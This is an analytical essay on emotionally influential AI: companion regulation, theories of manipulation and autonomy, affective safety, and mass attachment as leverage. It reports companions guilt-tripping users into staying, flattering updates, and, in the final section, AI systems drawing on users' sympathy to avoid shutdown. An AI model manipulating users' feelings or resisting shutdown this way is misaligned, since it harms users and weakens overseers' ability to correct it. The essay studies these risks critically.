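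The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. An unnecessary pop-up is a minor annoyance, but calling a user's mother without good reason could reveal a secret and discourage the user from confiding in anyone again. Companies should therefore require much stronger evidence before contacting a third party, as the measures do by reserving this step for clear danger to life or a major financial loss.

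Some protections don't require monitoring users' emotions. The two-hour reminder needs only a clock, and any companion chatbot can be trained to let people leave when they ask. But a clock is a crude safeguard, because participants in the British trial became more attached to friendly chatbots in sessions of five to ten minutes, which are too short to trigger the reminder.

Protecting the most vulnerable users increases the pressure on companies to monitor them. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises China's measures for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes taking people's mental state into account. The EU's list has a similar gap, since it does not mention loneliness. But a company that knows which users are lonely or depressed can tell which are easiest to exploit. If the law requires companies to collect this information, it should at least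 bar them from using it for training AI or marketing.

### Losing help that people value

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years when the service closed, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). She cried for days. Another woman, Yang Shuming, had recreated her boyfriend's voice and personality in Doubao after he died in a car accident in June. Four days after she finished, she learned that the feature would close. She told China Newsweek, in *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), that it felt like losing him again.

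Shutting down an AI companion can clearly distress its users, though they may grieve whether it comforted them, made them dependent, or both. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told ABC News that AI had given her support when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. For people in her position, a ban may remove the only support available at the time, even if human friends would be better.

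Song also suspects, as many others do, that the government wants women to give up virtual partners and have children. The measures do not mention birth rates, and officials give other reasons for them, such as risks to minors and to users' lives. Still, a state that can decide which emotional attachments are healthy has considerable power over private life and may use that power for its own purposes.

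Much of the harm in these cases came from how the companies closed the services. The measures require advance notice but set no minimum period, and Doubao gave its users less than two weeks. Regulators could require companies to wind services down more slowly and let users export their companion's settings and chat history. A rule that removed only the manipulative behaviour from companions would harm users much less than closing them, provided companies found it worthwhile to comply.

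### A voluntary standard

Companies can also adopt rules before legislators require them. In 2024 the IEEE, an international engineering association, published standard 7014 on "emulated empathy", its term for machines that appear to understand people's feelings. The standard covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states, and sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using them. It is broader than the companion laws, since it could cover both a classroom emotion detector and an AI girlfriend.

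No regulator fines a company for ignoring the standard, and the companies with the most to gain from clingy AI companions have the least reason to adopt it. It could still be useful where few laws apply, as is the case for adults in the United States. For example, a hospital or school could require suppliers to follow it and enforce the requirement through its contracts.

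## When emotional influence becomes manipulation or control

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only where regulators can show actual or likely significant harm, but an influence can be manipulative without harming anyone. These systems all affect feelings, or try to, in different ways and for different people's benefit:

| Case | Target of optimisation | Measure of emotion | Source of the feeling | Role of emotion | Main beneficiary |
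|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI job interviews | Match with top performers | Face and voice | Awareness of the score | Side effect | Employers |
| Facebook's 2012 experiment | None (a fixed rule) | Emotion words | Choice of friends' posts | Goal of a test | Researchers |
| Twitter's ranking | Engagement | Readers' ratings | Choice of tweets | Probably a side effect | The platform |
| XiaoIce | Conversation length | Estimated mood | Affectionate replies | Means | Microsoft and some users |
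| RLVER | Simulated mood | A language model's score | Praise and empathy | Goal | No real users yet |
| Companion apps' goodbyes | Unknown | Participants' ratings | Clingy replies | Possibly a means | App makers, if anyone |
| British trial | Relationship-seeking replies | Questionnaires | A friendly manner | Side effect | Nobody clearly |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Several signals, including users' ratings | None | Flattery | Means | Nobody for long |
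| Therabot | Good therapeutic practice | Symptom questionnaires | Exercises and support | Goal | Patients |
| Gemini's persuasion test | Changed beliefs, by instruction | None | Appeals to fear and guilt | Means | Researchers |

The role emotion plays in these systems isn't enough to tell which of them manipulate people. Knowing who benefits is more useful, since people mostly object to influence that serves somebody else, but it isn't enough either. A father who tricks his son into taking medicine manipulates him even though the son benefits.

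### The argument from autonomy

Many critics of emotional AI worry less about any particular harm than about autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe autonomy as the capacity to make independent decisions, for reasons that people recognise and endorse as their own. The argument that emotional AI threatens it has four premises:

1. Emotions direct people's attention, shape what they value and move them to act.
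2. A system that shapes emotions to serve its own objective therefore shapes choices without offering reasons.
3. Influence that bypasses reasoning is manipulation.
4. Manipulation undermines autonomy.

If all four are true, any AI system that steers its users' feelings towards its own objective undermines their autonomy, even if they enjoy using it.

The premise that emotion affects attention and choice has good support. Ifländer and colleagues describe emotions as filters that determine what a person notices, considers important and looks into further. For example, a woman anxious about her health may read every headline about cancer. But changing how people feel doesn't always change what they do. In the experiment that reordered feeds on X, hostile posts made readers angrier without detectably changing how long they stayed or what they reposted.

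Some emotional influence gives people reasons to act. If a chatbot frightens a hiker by correctly telling her that the ice ahead is thin, her fear is warranted and she has a reason to turn back. Even an image that adds no information can help people respond to facts they already know. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey of the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new.

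Other appeals give no relevant reason. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version, the robot told them what its computer vision system had counted, and in another, it said it would be happy if they used its guess. The appeal to its happiness influenced people significantly more, although a robot's happiness is irrelevant to the number of beans.

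Training by reward makes emotional appeals based on false claims more likely. Unless developers have built a check on accuracy into the reward, the system will warn people of an invented danger whenever that earns more reward than warning them of a real one.

The definition of manipulation as bypassing reason needs the most revision. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but almost nothing in the table, because a user who reads "You're leaving already?" can still think about whether to leave. If the definition is loosened to cover every influence that isn't an argument, wearing a smart suit to a job interview counts as manipulation, and so does ordinary friendship, since all communication affects feelings.

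A company's choice of which feelings to produce can be objectionable even if it can't avoid producing some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about the layout of canteens with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Some philosophers also deny that manipulation undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that people still make their own choices when others manipulate them, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, because courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve their own ends, even if the choice remains theirs.

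Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people question social conventions and pursue their own goals. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends to train for a triathlon, and she endorses this on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous by the usual tests, but that the app seems to have manipulated her. Readers who think the app merely persuaded her will not find the example convincing. Klenk and Hancock also conclude that researchers need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy, and can't deduce this from calling it manipulative. This practical conclusion doesn't depend much on Cordula's example.

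Users may also consent to emotional influence, as when a student asks a chatbot to cheer her up before an exam. But people's wishes can conflict. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. A companion that grants every immediate wish can work against the wishes its user cares about more.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't fully protect people either. Chavan and colleagues note that users who are fully aware of this still form deep attachments. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues retell the story of a blogger who fell in love with an AI without expecting or wanting to, and felt powerless to resist. Consent after months with an AI companion is also weaker evidence than consent at the start, because by then the companion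 has influenced what the user wants.

A narrower argument holds despite these objections. Emotional influence threatens autonomy if it affects what people do, either by giving them feelings that their situation doesn't warrant or through methods they would reject if they understood them.

### Faulty feelings, hidden influence and pressure

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulative appeals from acceptable ones. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. By this standard, it is manipulative to make a man feel guilty for going to bed, but not for hitting his brother.

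Nagging and emotional blackmail are hard to fit into this account, because people can see their situation accurately and still give in. In 2025 Noggle extended it to any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. A user who stays another half hour, despite knowing that she should sleep and that her AI companion isn't lonely, would be making this kind of mistake. But pressure may not always work this way, since giving in to a nag can be a sensible way to get some peace.

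Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Their account fits systems that collect personal data. They suggest that a psychiatrist's advert on a health website would be harmless, but not if the advertiser showed it only to people it suspected of depression, at the hours when they feel worst.

Open guilt trips are a problem for this account, because most people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that they are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, but that is hard to believe when an AI companion writes "Please don't leave, I need you!" A third group of theories explains such messages better, because it defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. But these theories don't easily explain why flattery can be manipulative, since it puts no pressure on anyone.

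Machines also raise a difficulty about intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards. A chatbot may have no such standards. If it has learned by trial and error that making users feel guilty keeps them talking, nobody intended to manipulate them, so some definitions would not count its behavior as manipulation.

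Michael Klenk offers a better definition of manipulation as careless influence, where the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons to the other person. This would cover a company that trains an AI companion to increase minutes of use and never checks how the companion does so, although the company could avoid the charge by checking.

### Harm in the process and in the outcome

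Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can be harmful. Process harm is the attack on a person's ability to reason, which they think every act of manipulation involves. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

Susser and colleagues consider the process harm more fundamental. They imagine someone who has tried all his life to overcome a bad habit and then finds that it has disappeared overnight. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

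This distinction explains why people can object to manipulation that did them good. It also implies, oddly, that a guilt trip harms the user even if she laughs at it. It seems more natural to say that the attempt wronged her or put her at risk, and that it harmed her only if it affected her reasoning.

### A crisis line, a companion and a calming feed

A crisis line counsellor tries to give a desperate caller hope by telling him that feelings like his often pass, and the caller decides to wait until morning. On Noggle's account this isn't manipulative, because despair had made the caller's future look worse than the facts justify, and hope corrects the error. The influence isn't hidden either, since people call such lines to get this kind of help.

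If the counsellor promises that he will feel fine tomorrow, she is manipulating him, because she has no grounds for saying so. She might still be right to say it. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified if it is the only way to save someone in immediate danger, although they expect such cases to be rare.

An AI companion that says it will miss its user is harder to defend. Guilt about leaving would be appropriate if she were leaving someone alone all evening, but an ordinary chatbot does no computing between messages, so it doesn't miss her while she is away. She also can't tell from the message whether training selected its words because they make people stay. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share, and this seems to be one.

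The best defence of the companion is that the user enjoys the fiction. Films also make people sad about characters who don't exist, and few would call that wrong, but a film doesn't use the sadness to keep the audience watching after it ends. If the user asked for a clingy character and leaves when she wants to, the sadness remains part of the story. It stops being harmless fiction when it affects a real decision, such as whether to go to sleep. Knox and colleagues suggest a warm reply that doesn't pressure the user to stay: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

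Suppose a social media platform secretly moves enraging posts down its feed, and its readers become calmer. If the old ranking had made them angrier than events justified, their calm fits the facts better, and Noggle's account gives no reason to object. If the posts were about a real danger, such as a factory poisoning the local water, their calm would be a mistake. A platform that lowers anger without checking what people are angry about will sometimes cause this mistake.

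Susser and colleagues would object to the secrecy even if every reader benefited. The platform's old ranking was just as secret, but that doesn't justify the secrecy of either one. The simplest remedy is to tell readers about the calmer feed and let them turn it off. The secrecy was unnecessary if they keep the feed on, and it overrode the wishes of any who turn it off.

Noggle's test works better for the crisis line and the companion, and the test of hidden influence works better for the feed. A sensible reviewer would ask both whether a feeling fits the facts and whether the person could find out what caused it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) sets a similarly demanding standard, under which the most emotionally intelligent system makes users feel better and increases their autonomy without using manipulative tactics.

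### Affective safety

In June 2026 Ifländer and colleagues proposed a new branch of AI safety called affective safety. It deals with harms that would not exist, or would be very different, if people had no emotions. They call a system unsafe if it meets at least one of the first two of these conditions and also the third:

1. It represents, infers or optimises people's emotional states.
2. It causally influences those states.
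3. This causes harm even in normal use.

Almost every chatbot and feed meets the second condition, so in practice a system's safety depends on whether it causes harm. Ifländer and colleagues define harm broadly, to include damage to a person's wellbeing, emotional autonomy or ability to manage their own feelings, whether or not the person recognises it. The disputes about autonomy therefore apply to their proposal too, but it usefully covers systems with no emotional purpose. It also covers harms that build up over many outputs that each look harmless, which tests of single replies miss.

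They distinguish three kinds of harm:

- **Estrangement from one's own emotions.** A person's feelings gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history and values.
- **Unfair treatment of groups.** Systems misread some people's emotions in stereotyped ways, for example by attributing anger to Black people.
- **Damage to relationships.** Users may invest in a companion that has nothing at stake, or lose patience with human friends. Their partners and families also bear some of the cost, although they never chose the AI.

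Unfair treatment is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers can show a system the same scenario several times, changing only the person's sex or race each time, and compare the emotions it reports. Damage to relationships is harder to measure, but experiments can at least test whether a chatbot makes people less willing to apologise.

Estrangement is the most original of the three and the hardest to test. Suppose a companion slowly makes a woman indifferent to her choir. Ifländer and colleagues argue that she can't easily notice what she has stopped caring about, because she would have relied on her emotions to draw her attention to it. Asking her whether she feels like herself would therefore show little. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, makes a related distinction between having real authority over one's decisions and feeling that one has it. A system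 could strengthen that feeling while reducing the person's actual authority.

Some measurements wouldn't depend on her noticing the change. With consent, researchers could record what people care about before they start using a companion, then check a year later how they spend their time. Randomly assigning people to different versions would help separate the companion's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers could also withdraw the companion for a month to see whether old interests return, or show people their earlier answers and ask whether they endorse the change.

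Such a study could show that a companion had changed people's feelings, but not that the new feelings weren't really theirs. People also leave choirs when they fall in love or have a baby, and we don't usually call that estrangement. To decide whether Cordula has grown or lost herself, we have to judge how the app changed her and whether she would accept the change if she knew how. Estrangement is therefore partly a philosophical question, but evidence can still help answer it.

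The idea of a harm that its victims can't see also carries a danger, because anyone who disapproves of how other people live can claim to have found one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the charge of manipulation can itself be used to undermine people's choices. A regulator would need strong independent evidence to override users' own reports.

### What would count as emotional control

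If "emotional control" meant any influence on emotion, every sad song would control its listeners. A stricter definition has four conditions:

- **Dependable:** the system can produce the intended feeling in a particular person most of the times it tries.
- **Lasting:** the effect persists for weeks or months, or the system can keep renewing it.
- **Hard to leave:** the person can't stop using the system, or can stop only at a high emotional cost.
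- **Serving another's ends:** the feelings serve a purpose that the person did not choose.

Ordinary influences meet some of these conditions. A horror film dependably frightens people, but they chose to watch it and can walk out. A good therapist may have a dependable and lasting effect on a patient's moods, but toward goals the patient set. An abusive husband can meet all four conditions, so the definition also covers what people can do to each other without technology.

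Most experiments on emotional AI were not designed to test for control. They mostly report averages, which don't show how reliably a system influences any one person. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot try to make the same person feel curious on 20 randomly chosen days and behave neutrally on 20 others, then count how often it succeeded. To find out whether people can stop using a chatbot, researchers would have to let participants use it as much as they liked and later ask them to stop.

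An AI companion can be hard to leave even if it never asks the user to stay. Human relationships end when people quarrel, move away or die, but an AI companion can last indefinitely. Knox and colleagues quote a user of the companion app Replika who believed the AI's existence depended on their conversations and worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped.

Designers could build an ending into an AI companion, but that can hurt too. Children were distressed when their Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this might also make it easier to part from an AI companion.

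### Mass attachment as leverage

If one organisation controls companions that millions of people are attached to, it could gain leverage by threatening those companions or mobilising them. A company might use this leverage to fight a law, a state might use it against its opponents, and an AI system might benefit from it when people want to switch the system off.

*emotional attachment to ais opens doors to problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are much more open to influence from those close to them than from strangers. If an AI companion takes a friend's place, it gains some of the influence that friend had.

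A company can also change every copy of a companion with one instruction, whereas human friends disagree with each other and nobody can change all their opinions overnight. Knox and colleagues point out that xAI's instructions to its chatbot Grok restricted what it said about Donald Trump and the company's owner, Elon Musk, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan. These are general assistants, but companions use similar technology. Companions could also influence people who don't use them, through friends who do.

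Companies can already take away what people are attached to. *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy* (Aulbach, 2024) recounts how Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app in early 2023, leaving users heartbroken. A company could use the threat of such a loss as leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI companion has 20 million adult users in one country and tells them that a proposed law would permanently change its personality. If 1% of them write to their representatives, they will send 200,000 letters. The companion wouldn't have to change anyone's mind, since its users would already be on its side, and AI has been most effective at getting people to sign petitions they already agreed with.

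Attachment could protect an AI system too. Knox and colleagues use the term "empathic shutdown problem" for people's refusal to switch off a companion even if they believe it is dangerous. In an experiment they cite, people left a small robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being turned off, and many said they felt compassion for it. Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job after he disclosed confidential information and campaigned for the rights of the chatbot LaMDA, which had reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off.

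Evidence on persuasion gives some reason to doubt that such leverage would be powerful. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, another LessWrong post, concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and that a misaligned AI couldn't rely on it. But it also calls for more research on the long-term influence of companions.

A company could also lose its leverage by using it, because people love a particular character, and a companion that starts campaigning may no longer seem like the one they knew. Attachment led Replika's users to turn on the company when their companions changed, and GPT-4o's admirers to protest against OpenAI when it removed the model. A company would have more success asking for something that fits the character and the relationship, such as help keeping the companion as it is.

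A commenter on the post about attachment argues that schools, companies and nations exploit people's attachments too, so the danger isn't specific to AI. This is true, and societies have survived a great deal of propaganda. But an AI companion can remember a man's divorce and choose different words for him than for his neighbour, which a nation can't do. It also speaks to each person in private, whereas rivals and journalists can see a public campaign and answer it. Outsiders might still notice if millions of companions began asking for the same thing.

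The risk depends heavily on whether users' affection for an AI companion would lead them to support causes outside the relationship. A man might lose sleep to comfort his AI girlfriend and still ignore her advice on how to vote. Experiments with strangers and ordinary assistants don't answer this question. It is more plausible that users would resist a companion's shutdown, because they would be acting to protect the companion itself.

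Mustafa Suleyman, in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, proposes removing the source of this sympathy. He argues that AI must never say that it suffers or wishes to live beyond human control, and that developers should remove the illusion of consciousness from their products. Knox and colleagues also want companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering by default, but they allow an exception if the designers genuinely believe that their system deserves moral protection. Without this exception, Suleyman's rule would remove a possible warning along with the manipulation, because a system trained never to say that it suffers would not say so even if it did.
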